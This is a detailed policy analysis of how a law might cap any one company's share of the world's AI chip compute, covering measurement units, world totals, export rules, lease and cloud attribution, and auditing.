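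Counting operations per second solves that problem, but a chip works faster on shorter numbers. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers. A law that allowed 10²⁰ operations per second without specifying the number format could mean either 50,000 H100s or 100,000.

Number formats are easy to mix by accident. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a proposal for international limits by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, equates 10¹⁸ operations per second with roughly 1,000 H100s or 100 B200s. That would make a B200 ten times as powerful as an H100, but by CSIS's figures it is only 2.3 times as powerful. Aguirre's numbers are consistent if the H100 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and the B200 figure is for 4-bit.

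US export rules account for different number formats by measuring chips in total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length of the numbers in bits, so an H100 scores about 15,800 on both 8-bit and 16-bit work. If a chip's score varies by format, the highest one counts. The GB300's GPUs are especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, so each one equals 3.8 H100s in TPP but only about 2.5 in H100e, which counts 8-bit operations. A company that bought only GB300s would therefore have about 50% more compute when measured by TPP than by H100e. Which measure is fairer depends on how much of the company's work can run on 4-bit numbers.

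Neither unit measures memory. To write an answer, a chip has to read the model's numbers from memory repeatedly, so a chip with fast memory can serve more users than its arithmetic speed suggests. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that US limits on chip exports to most countries did not count H20s.

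The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), has since written a rule that uses both measures. From January 2026, it has considered sales to China case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 TPP and has memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The law firm Pillsbury describes these limits as covering chips up to Nvidia's H200. A two-part test works well for deciding whether one model of chip may be sold, but a cap on total holdings that used both measures would need a second limit, on total memory bandwidth, and a figure for the world's total memory bandwidth.

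An ownership cap should ignore how chips are networked. Chips with slow connections can still serve customers and run small experiments, and a company could escape a network test by splitting up its clusters. Networking does matter for training, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. President Biden's 2023 order on AI applied its cluster threshold only to data centres with networks of at least 100 gigabits per second. But Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* warns that newer methods, such as Google's DiPaCo, may let developers train frontier models over slower links and avoid the threshold.

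A cap in megawatts is attractive because a regulator can check it against electricity bills. But chips do more work per watt each year. Epoch AI's estimates, based on OpenAI's figures for power and compute, imply about 515 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2023 and about 917 two years later. A company limited to a fixed number of megawatts could therefore have increased its compute by about a third each year by replacing old chips. This would favour whichever company could afford to replace them most often.

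A limit in dollars would have a similar problem, since chips' cost-effectiveness improves by about 30% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It would also favour the biggest buyers. Hyperscalers pay Nvidia lower prices, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip ownership adjusts for, and Google avoids most of Nvidia's profit margin on its TPUs. A dollar limit would also have to specify which costs count. Google spent about $12–13 billion on TPU chips in 2025, and several times that once servers, networks and buildings are included.

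A law could also limit how many operations a company performs in a month, instead of how much hardware it has. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) shows that the two limits would affect research differently. Of 36 innovations used in two leading open models, nine needed almost no operations to test but could still need many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading training across GPUs, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. A monthly budget would barely affect such work, while a strict hardware limit could stop it. But a monthly budget would let a company stockpile idle chips, which an ownership cap is meant to prevent.

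H100e and TPP are the best of these units for an ownership cap, as long as somebody can revise them. The United States used to limit computer exports in millions of theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised the limits, and a later rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006) replaced the unit with "weighted teraflops". A range of 75,000 to 190,000 in the old unit became 0.04 to 0.1 in the new one (Bureau of Industry and Security, *License Exceptions TSR and APP Levels*). Given the experience with the UHF discount in television, a compute law should require the regulator to review its conversion factors on a fixed timetable, but not let it change the limit itself.

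### A percentage of what?

AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Some were not yet running, because chips take time to deliver and install. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was operating if the delay was three months, and about 12 million if it was six.

The table gives each developer's share of the three totals, using Epoch AI's median estimates of the compute each one used in December 2025.

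| Developer | Share of 20 million (sold) | Share of 16 million (operating, 3-month delay) | Share of 12 million (operating, 6-month delay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8.7% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 7.9% | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Anthropic | 6.0% | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 5.0% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 3.1% | 3.8% | 5.1% |

With the middle total, OpenAI exceeds a 10% cap on use and DeepMind falls below it by 17,000 H100e. That gap is about 1% of DeepMind's compute, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate. With the largest total, no developer exceeds the cap. With the smallest, OpenAI and DeepMind both do, and Anthropic falls just below it. If Jensen's 5% threshold for closer supervision applied to use, it would cover three, four or all five developers, depending on the total (Meta's lab is just under 5% of the largest one). Falling just below the cap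 matters less if the law also sets a lower threshold that triggers review, because the company is then already under review.

The middle total is probably the best of the three for a cap on use. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. However, Nvidia may record some sales before a cloud company receives the chips, so the full delay could be longer.

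The law must count a company's chips and the world's chips in the same way. Google owned about 5 million H100e of the 20 million sold, or about 4 million of the 16 million operating. Both come to 25%, so Google would exceed a 20% ownership cap on either basis, and no other company would. Dividing Google's 5 million by the 16 million operating would wrongly give it 31%. For an ownership cap, counting chips from delivery is safer, because if only operating chips counted, a company could keep any number of others in a warehouse.

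A national total would produce different shares. The five American hyperscalers own 71% of the world's compute, so Google's share of a total that included only American-owned chips could be as high as 35%, though it would be somewhat lower because other American companies own chips too. If the total included only chips located in the United States, a company at the limit could build its next data centre in Norway and use it for the same work.

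A global total has the opposite weakness. If Chinese companies built a lot of new compute, every American company's share would fall, though American customers would depend on those companies as much as before. This makes little difference at present, because Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total, and leaving them out would raise Google's share from 25% to about 26%. A drafter could use a global total now and later exclude chips that domestic customers cannot rent, if the number of such chips grows.

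Finally, the total could cover all AI chips or only those used for frontier AI. The five developers in the table used about 6.1 million H100e between them. If that were the total, OpenAI would have 28% and DeepMind 26%. This seems a better measure of an AI race, but the line between frontier and other uses is hard to enforce. By outside estimates, Meta used roughly half its compute for frontier AI in mid-2025 and half for choosing posts and advertisements, and it then shifted its priorities sharply toward frontier AI. A company could keep its official share low by assigning chips to advertising, then reassign them when it wanted to train a model. The law should therefore count every chip capable of frontier work, whatever its current use.

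### How quickly a limit goes out of date

A cap set at a fixed quantity of compute would quickly become outdated. A cap of 4 million H100e would have been 20% of the chips sold by the end of 2025. The world's stock of compute tripled that year, and if it kept tripling, the same cap would be under 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. The 45 MHz limit on American spectrum took about three decades to fall from a quarter of the total to 4%, while a compute cap would fall that far in 20 months if the stock tripled every year.

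A share cap adjusts to the growth of the total, but a company can reach it quickly. If a company starts with share *s* and multiplies its compute by *g* each year while the world multiplies its own by *w*, its share after *t* years is:

*s* × (*g*/*w*)^*t*

Epoch AI gives an example in which two companies together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year, so it doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025. At those growth rates, its 11% share of operating compute would reach 20% in a little over two years.

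Epoch AI calls this illustration naive, and two years is a short record for predicting the next five. Growth this fast would also have to end, because once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as the world makes new ones. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require more than doubling worldwide capital spending each year, and that spending is already near $1 trillion. The example is still a good reason to set a cap before companies reach it.

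A share cap, like the one on bank deposits, lets every company grow along with the total. A company at a 10% cap can add one chip for every nine that others add, and at a 20% cap, one for every four. If the world's compute tripled in a year, a company at the cap could triple its own. A share cap is therefore suited to keeping one company from getting far ahead of the others, but not to keeping AI in general from becoming too powerful.

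The regulator would also have to publish the total often. If it did so once a year while compute tripled, a nominal 20% cap would fall to 7% of the true total by the end of the year. With quarterly updates, it would fall only to about 15% before each update. Tying the limit to GDP, as Senators Brown and Kaufman proposed for banks, would be far too strict for an industry that grows so much faster than the economy.

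A company's share of total compute can also rise when the company does nothing. If several cloud companies went bankrupt and scrapped their older chips, the total would fall, and a company just under the limit could end up over it. Lawmakers could specify that a company breaks the cap only by acquiring more compute, so that it isn't punished for its rivals' failures.

### Ceilings in treaty proposals

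Some proposals for international treaties set absolute ceilings on processing speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists a ceiling of 10¹⁹ operations per second from Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one of 10²⁰ from Aguirre. Both are tiny compared with the total processing speed of the largest companies' fleets.

| Ceiling (operations per second) | Number of H100s, 8-bit | Number of H100s, 16-bit | Compute OpenAI used, as a multiple of the 8-bit figure | Compute Google owned, as a multiple of the 8-bit figure |
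|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 5,000 | 10,000 | About 350 | About 1,000 |
| 10²⁰ | 50,000 | 100,000 | About 35 | About 100 |

Even one site can be well above the higher ceiling. Amazon's campus in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, held about 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* explain that Aguirre's ceiling applies to the speed at which one AI system runs, measured roughly by the cluster it runs on. OpenAI could comply by splitting its chips among 35 systems instead of giving up 97% of them. Copying 10²⁰ into an ownership law would therefore produce a far stricter limit.

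The treaty proposals set absolute limits because they are meant to stop anyone from building an AI system too powerful to control. But an absolute limit has to fall as algorithms improve, and Aguirre acknowledges that cheaper hardware will make such limits harder to maintain. Limiting hardware would do little to slow that improvement in algorithms. Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 innovations could have been developed under a cap of eight H100s. The true share may be smaller, because he counted only the experiments in published papers and not the failed attempts before them.

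### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most detailed quantity limits any government has written for AI chips are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued it on 15 January 2025, days before leaving office. The rule limited where chips could go, not how many one company could own. It mainly aimed to keep advanced chips from reaching China through other countries and to keep the most powerful AI in the United States and allied countries.

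The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, received an allocation.

| Who the limit applied to | Limit | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Each country in the middle group | 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027 | 49,900, or double with a government agreement |
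| One buyer making small orders | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 |
| An approved company from the US or an ally | At most 25% of its compute outside the US and its allies, and 7% in any one country there; for US companies, at least half in the US | No fixed number |
| An approved company from the middle group | A ceiling that rose each year | 100,000 by the end of 2025, 270,000 by 2026 and 320,000 by 2027 |

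Exporters needed a licence for each large sale. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that officials would presume approval until a country reached its allocation and refuse licences after that. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the allocation as enough for foreign governments, hospitals and local businesses. A government could double its country's allocation by aligning its technology security and export controls with those of the United States.

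The exemption for small orders, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), sensibly treated the ultimate parent company that owns the chips as the buyer and counted shipments from all exporters together. A company could not get more by ordering through subsidiaries or using several suppliers. However, small orders did not count toward the country's allocation, and the exemption set no limit on the number of buyers. Thirty unrelated companies in one country could together have imported more chips in a year than the country's allocation for three years.

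The percentage limits favoured the largest companies because each limit was based on the company's own total. Under the 7% limit, Google, with 5 million H100e, could have put 350,000 in Malaysia, seven times Malaysia's basic allocation, while a cloud company with 100,000 could have put only 7,000 there. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* argued that the rule was designed to give Google, Microsoft and Amazon a significant advantage over foreign providers. Oracle, a smaller American hyperscaler, had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably exceed the limit. A compute cap needs to apply to a company's share of the whole market, because a percentage of its own holdings grows with the company.

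The rule also shows how hard it is to set quantities years ahead. CSIS objects that the country allocations shrink as chips improve, since 50,000 H100s become 13,200 GB300s. The amount of compute stays the same and only the number of chips falls, but the allocation would have shrunk very quickly as a share of the world total. The yearly ceilings for approved companies from the middle group would also have fallen behind, because they rose by only 19% in 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* described the three-year plan as a way to give industry predictability, and said the bureau declined to set allocations for later years because the technology and security needs were changing.

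The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". AP News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) attributed the decision to complaints from the technology industry and other countries. None of these objections was about TPP as a unit, which US export rules still use. Because the allocations never took effect, nobody knows whether officials could have kept an accurate count or how buyers would have responded.

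The officials told their staff not to enforce the rule and promised to formally repeal and replace it. A copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations checked in late August 2026 still included the 7% and 50% limits. That is another reason to write a compute cap into a statute.

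## Counting leased and shared compute

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) attributes ownership of virtually all of that capacity to their cloud partners, so a cap on legal ownership would count almost none of it against either company. An attribution rule has to cover contracts as well as legal ownership. The hardest contracts to handle are those that give two companies different kinds of power over the same chips.

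### The Colossus lease

In May 2026, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from SpaceX, which develops competing AI models. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at about 300,000 H100e. SpaceX had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, the older site's mix of chips was unsuitable for training SpaceX's Grok models, and Anthropic uses it for inference.

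The deal soon grew to include part of Colossus 2. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). After three months, either side could end it on 90 days' notice.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that the terms had changed by October. Anthropic now expected to pay up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity. The 90-day exit remained, but neither side could use it until fixed periods ended in January and March 2027. SpaceX could therefore have all the chips back by about the end of May 2027.

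Anthropic decides what runs on these chips today, but SpaceX can decide who will have them next summer. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said it "might need it back at some point" if compute became very scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Willison (2026) quotes another post in which Musk reserved the right to reclaim the compute over how Anthropic's AI behaves. That post is not a contract term, but SpaceX can use the 90-day exit for any reason.

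SpaceX might still find it hard to cut off such a valuable customer. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that SpaceX makes more than half its money from renting compute to those two companies.

### Long leases and dedicated sites

Most of Anthropic's other compute comes from longer commitments. Its IPO filing shows that it must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. It owes the money only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity.

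By contrast, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, calculated from the same filing that by the end of June Anthropic had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. The lease and cloud figures may overlap, so adding them could count some capacity twice. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. If it replaced rented chips with its own, its holdings under an ownership test would jump even though it had no more compute than before.

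Signed leases give a regulator early warning. A November amendment listed $900.9 billion of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with about half due before the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). A cap should count leased chips only once the tenant can use them, because data centres often open late and some never open. But a screen could include signed leases, so that a review starts before the capacity exists.

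Some sites exist mainly for one tenant. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is its only or main user. Anthropic probably also uses an Amazon site in Mississippi. Together, the two sites could provide 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, around half of Anthropic's compute. Amazon owns the hardware, but if Anthropic left, the campus would be much less useful to Amazon, at least until it found another customer of that size.

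OpenAI rents compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and it also signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Each supplier knows how much it rents to OpenAI, but none can work out OpenAI's total from its own records. A law that counted a lease only when one cloud company supplied most of a developer's compute would miss almost all the compute OpenAI rents.

The chain may also include more than two companies. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out to its own customers. A rule that counted only the legal owner and the final user would leave out Microsoft, which decides who gets the chips.

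### Investments that return as rent

Cloud companies often invest in the developers that rent from them. In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies received shares or rights to some of the developers' revenue. To varying degrees, they also gained rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions and to limit the developers' dealings with others. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services, so the investors got part of their money back as rent.

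The arrangements have become more complicated since then. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and that Amazon's stake in Anthropic cannot exceed 12%. The chip company Broadcom helps finance Anthropic's chip rent through $42 billion of notes, whose 9% interest compounds instead of being paid in cash.

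These ties give investors influence, but treating them as control of compute would produce strange results. If Amazon's stake and contracts met the Federal Reserve's control test for banks, all of Anthropic's compute would count as Amazon's, including the chips Anthropic rents from SpaceX in Memphis. If Google also met the test, the same chips would count as Google's too, even though owning shares in Anthropic doesn't let either company choose what runs on them.

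A compute law should use shareholdings to decide which companies belong to one corporate group. For a minority investor outside the group, the law should count only the chips that the investor itself owns or can direct.

### Joint ventures and special-purpose companies

A technology company may build a data centre with a developer or outside investors and put the assets into a separate company. Epoch AI says some of xAI's data centres are set up this way and Meta's Hyperion will be too. It still attributes the compute to the technology company, because it wants to know who controls the chips and does not apply strict legal criteria.

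A cap that divided a joint venture's chips according to shareholdings would be easy to exploit. If Meta owned 20% of a venture and had the sole right to use its 500,000 H100e, the rule would count only 100,000 toward Meta's cap. It would assign the other 400,000 to the other investors, who might be pension funds with no means of training a model.

It is better to count all the venture's chips toward the total of each partner that can decide how to use them. A guarantee of the venture's debts is also a warning sign, since banks used guaranteed shell companies to hide their exposure before 2008. A bank that holds title to chips only as security for a loan should not count as their owner unless it repossesses them and starts renting them out.

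### Models that run on a partner's chips

Developers also let cloud companies sell access to their models. A business can use an OpenAI model through Microsoft, or Anthropic's Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the cloud company runs the model on its own chips.

Accounting rules do not reliably show whose compute is being used when a cloud company sells access to a developer's model. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic pays for the chips, records all the sales as revenue and passes part of the money to the cloud company. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the sales from Microsoft's service and did not pay for the compute. In both cases, the developer may be unable to move the chips to other work, such as research.

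Epoch AI follows the companies' accounts, so it counts the chips that run hosted models in Anthropic's total but not in OpenAI's. These chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and excluding them would reduce its share of operating compute from 7.4% to about 6.7%. For OpenAI, including them could add as much as 25% to the chips it rented directly, which would raise its share from 10.9% to as much as 13.6%.

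If a cap is meant to limit how much AI labour one company commands, the chips a cloud company uses to serve a developer's model should count toward the cloud company's cap, because it can stop serving that model and run something else. This rule lets a developer have partners serve its customers and keep more of its own allowance for training. It also doesn't address secret loyalties, which require auditing the model regardless of who owns the chips.

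### Remote access under export controls

Compute rented from abroad raises a similar question, which US export controls largely did not address until November 2026. The US restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its rules, and confirmed this in 2014.

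In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act to narrow the gap. The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Department of Commerce. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes one sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, saying that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy."

BIS then acted under its existing powers. Its new rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS (2026) said it was meant to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to a restricted company. Restricted companies are those based in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo, and those elsewhere whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

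Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains several features that a compute cap could borrow:

- The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work and data as a single system.
- The rule covers later changes of use, so a data centre may need a licence if it takes on a restricted customer after the chips arrive.
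- A restricted company cannot escape by renting through a subsidiary in an unrestricted country, because BIS looks at the ultimate parent.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including several of its licence exceptions. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January, so it may still change the details. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier remote-access deals could be challenged.

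Counting data centres together only when they are linked would be too weak for an ownership cap. A customer could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites and stay below the threshold at every one, while having 7,000 in total. A cap must add up all of a company's compute, whether or not a network connects the sites. Lawmakers would also need a separate legal basis for the cap, because export controls do not cover chips that one American company rents from another inside the United States.

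### Three attribution rules

The simplest ways to attribute compute can each be written in a sentence:

1. **Count the owner:** "A company holds every AI chip to which it, or any company in its group, has legal title."
2. **Count the user:** "A company holds every AI chip for which it, or any company in its group, can choose the work, under any kind of contract."
3. **Count both:** "A company holds every AI chip that it owns or for which it can choose the work. No chip counts twice toward the same company."

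The table uses the Colossus lease as a first test. It adds the 300,000 H100e at Colossus 1 to the compute Anthropic used in December 2025 and leaves everything else unchanged. This assumes SpaceX owned all the compute its own developer used at the time, which was nearly true. The last two columns show an imaginary cloud company that owns 12% of the world's compute and rents it equally to 10,000 unrelated customers. All percentages are shares of the 16 million H100e in operation.

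| Rule | SpaceX | Anthropic | Cloud company | Each of its customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the owner | Just under 4% | About 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Count the user | 2% | 9.3% | About 0% | 0.001% |
| Count both | Just under 4% | 9.3% | 12% | 0.001% |

A cap that counts compute only against its owner would not cover Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies over the cap could also avoid it easily by selling their chips to an investment fund and immediately leasing them back. Yet a 10% cap would cover the imaginary cloud company even though it did none of its own AI work. Including that company would be a mistake if the law were meant to stop one developer from getting too far ahead. It would make more sense if lawmakers feared high rental prices, because 10,000 small customers would have little bargaining power.

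Under the user rule, the imaginary cloud company escapes the cap completely, and Google might too. Google's 25% of world compute includes the chips it rents to others, and it says that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud division. Some of that runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers, so the amount available for other companies' work is uncertain. But if outside customers control at least a fifth of Google's chips, the user rule would reduce Google's share of world compute to 20% or less.

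The user rule also doesn't account for how quickly an owner can take chips back. If the imaginary cloud company leased out its chips only on monthly contracts, it could go from almost no counted compute to 12% of the world total within a few weeks. A regulator that waited until the company started using the chips would be too late to prevent the increase.

Counting compute toward both its owner and the developer using it applies the cap to both companies, but it counts the 300,000 H100e at Colossus 1 twice, once for SpaceX and once for Anthropic. Company shares could add up to as much as 200%. The double counting is harmless as long as the law divides each company's holdings by the number of chips that exist. A 20% cap would still guarantee at least five owners and at least five users, though they might be the same five companies. If the regulator divided by the double-counted total instead,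 Google's 25% share could be calculated as 12.5%.

A more serious drawback is that an owner near the cap may prefer to keep its chips rather than rent them out, because they count toward its limit either way. That would hurt universities and start-ups that need to rent.

Separate limits on ownership and use would work better than counting rented chips at half. Counting them at half would restore some of the incentive, but the UHF discount in television shows that an arbitrary discount can last a long time and leave a lot uncounted. A company might, for example, be allowed to own up to 20% of compute but use no more than 10%. A company that owned 18% would then have to rent at least 8% of the world's compute to others, and the imaginary cloud company could stay in business with its 12%. On the December 2025 estimates, Google would exceed the ownership limit and OpenAI would exceed the use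 limit. Google DeepMind would be just below the use limit, but Google's other uses would probably take the whole company over it.

The two limits should count anyone who can decide who rents the chips next as an owner, including companies like Microsoft that rent chips in order to rent them out again. Without this rule, a large cloud company could lease its entire fleet from small firms and stay at zero under the ownership limit.

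### Which signs of control matter

The best sign that a company controls chips is that it can reallocate them. If it can stop answering customers' questions and start a training run on the same chips the next day, without asking anyone, it should count as the user. This test separates a developer that rents whole clusters from a business that pays a cloud company to run Claude. The business chooses its questions, but not the model or what the chips do for other customers.

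A developer should count leased chips from the first day, however long the contract, with a quarterly average to smooth out brief bursts of use. A law that counted only leases longer than a year would encourage companies to write 90-day leases and keep renewing them. SpaceX has already cited its short exit clause to argue that its business was not "substantially dependent" on Anthropic, and that it therefore did not have to file the agreements with its listing documents. Contract length matters more for the owner, because a company that cannot reclaim its chips for five years has much less power over them than one that can reclaim them in 90 days.

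If one developer uses nearly all of a site, the regulator can reasonably presume that the developer controls the work there. That presumption should hold even if the owner finds a token second tenant for 2% of the chips. Exclusive use of a site is poor evidence of how much compute a company uses overall, so a developer's total should include everything it rents, whether from one cloud company or five.

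Veto rights should be classified by what they block. Almost every cloud company can suspend a customer for breaking the law or failing to pay, so counting all vetoes would treat almost every cloud company as the user of the chips it rents out. A right to approve a developer's training runs, or to stop it from renting elsewhere, is much closer to control. The FTC study is useful here because it examined the rights behind the partnerships as well as the size of each investment.

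Revenue share is the weakest sign of control. In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their partnership, and OpenAI stopped receiving any share of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's service. This change gave neither company new power to decide how the chips were used. A revenue share may still be a reason to check the contract for other rights.

A regulator could not examine every cloud contract in this much detail, so the law could exempt customers that use less than 10,000 H100e in total, about 0.06% of operating compute. The threshold would have to cover all of a customer's suppliers, or large developers would divide their orders. Above it, the law could presume that a tenant uses the chips dedicated to it and let the company present evidence to the contrary. The chips should count toward the company's limit until it proves its case. Otherwise, it could keep using them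 through years of litigation. DISH's dispute over its bidders lasted seven years.

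## Checking who holds how much

The public data on who owns and uses AI chips are mostly outsiders' estimates. They are good enough to show that Google would be over a 20% cap on ownership, but not whether Google DeepMind would be over a 10% cap on use. A regulator would need better numbers, most of which companies already have in their own records.

### How outsiders estimate compute

Estimates of compute ownership start from the sellers' financial accounts. Epoch AI uses reported and estimated prices to convert Nvidia's revenue into chip counts, then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia has said that slightly over half of its data-centre revenue comes from its five largest cloud and hyperscale customers, and analysts estimate each customer's share.

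Epoch AI then compares the result with the companies' spending. According to analysts' figures, Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had held in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI boom. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised the share to about 13%. It also allows for the lower prices that hyperscalers pay. If they make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. With half the market and a discount of 5% to 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips per dollar.

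A few disclosures can replace much of this guesswork. CoreWeave told investors how many GPUs it had at the end of 2024 and reported its power capacity every quarter in 2025. Epoch AI's 90% range for CoreWeave's holdings at the end of 2025 is 811,000 to 866,000 H100e, with the top only 7% above the bottom. For Google's fleet, the range is 4.25 to 5.85 million, with the top 38% above the bottom.

Estimating use is harder. Epoch AI converts the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025 into chips by assuming that OpenAI's suppliers bought Nvidia's models in the same mix as everyone else. A second method, based on OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill, gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million from the power method. For the end of 2024, however, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e, nearly a third more than the power method.

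The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The figure for its power capacity, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo OpenAI wrote to its own investors about Anthropic, a rival. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or a burst of growth late in the year could explain the difference, but outsiders can't tell whether either does.

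For DeepMind, Epoch AI multiplies the compute Google owns by the fraction in operation and by DeepMind's share of that:

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 = 1.58 million H100e

The last number is the least certain, with a 90% range of 32% to 67%, because Epoch AI has to guess DeepMind's share of Google's cloud compute and its share of the rest.

The table turns Epoch AI's ranges into shares of the 16 million H100e in operation, treating that total as exact.

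| Developer | Share of operating compute (90% range) | Over a 10% cap on use? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7.8–13.7% | Cannot tell |
| Google DeepMind | 6.3–15.9% | Cannot tell |
| Anthropic | 5.3–10.8% | Probably not |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 3.8–10.3% | Probably not |
| SpaceXAI | 3.4–4.4% | No |

A court should not fine a company on evidence like this. Outsiders can more easily judge whether a company complies with an ownership cap, at least for the largest company. Google's estimated share is 21% to 29% of the 20 million H100e sold, so it would exceed a 20% cap even at the low end.

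### Returns and audits

A law could require every company above a certain size to file a quarterly return listing its chips by model and site, along with who owns each group of chips and which company decides what it runs. Companies should report chip counts and leave the regulator to convert them into a common unit. Tesla told investors in 2025 that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training, but did not explain how it had calculated that figure.

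A company that filed a false return would risk being caught, because most of its chips would appear in somebody else's return too. A cloud company would report the chips it rents to a developer, and the developer would report renting them. Chipmakers would report their sales. Auditors could then compare the returns with invoices, leases and electricity bills.

Returns would also remove the biggest source of error in the DeepMind estimate, especially if the cap applied to Google as a whole. The regulator would only have to separate Google's own use from its cloud customers' use, and Google needs that information to bill them. It would not have to decide whether a particular experiment served DeepMind or the advertising business, which Epoch AI admits is unclear even in principle.

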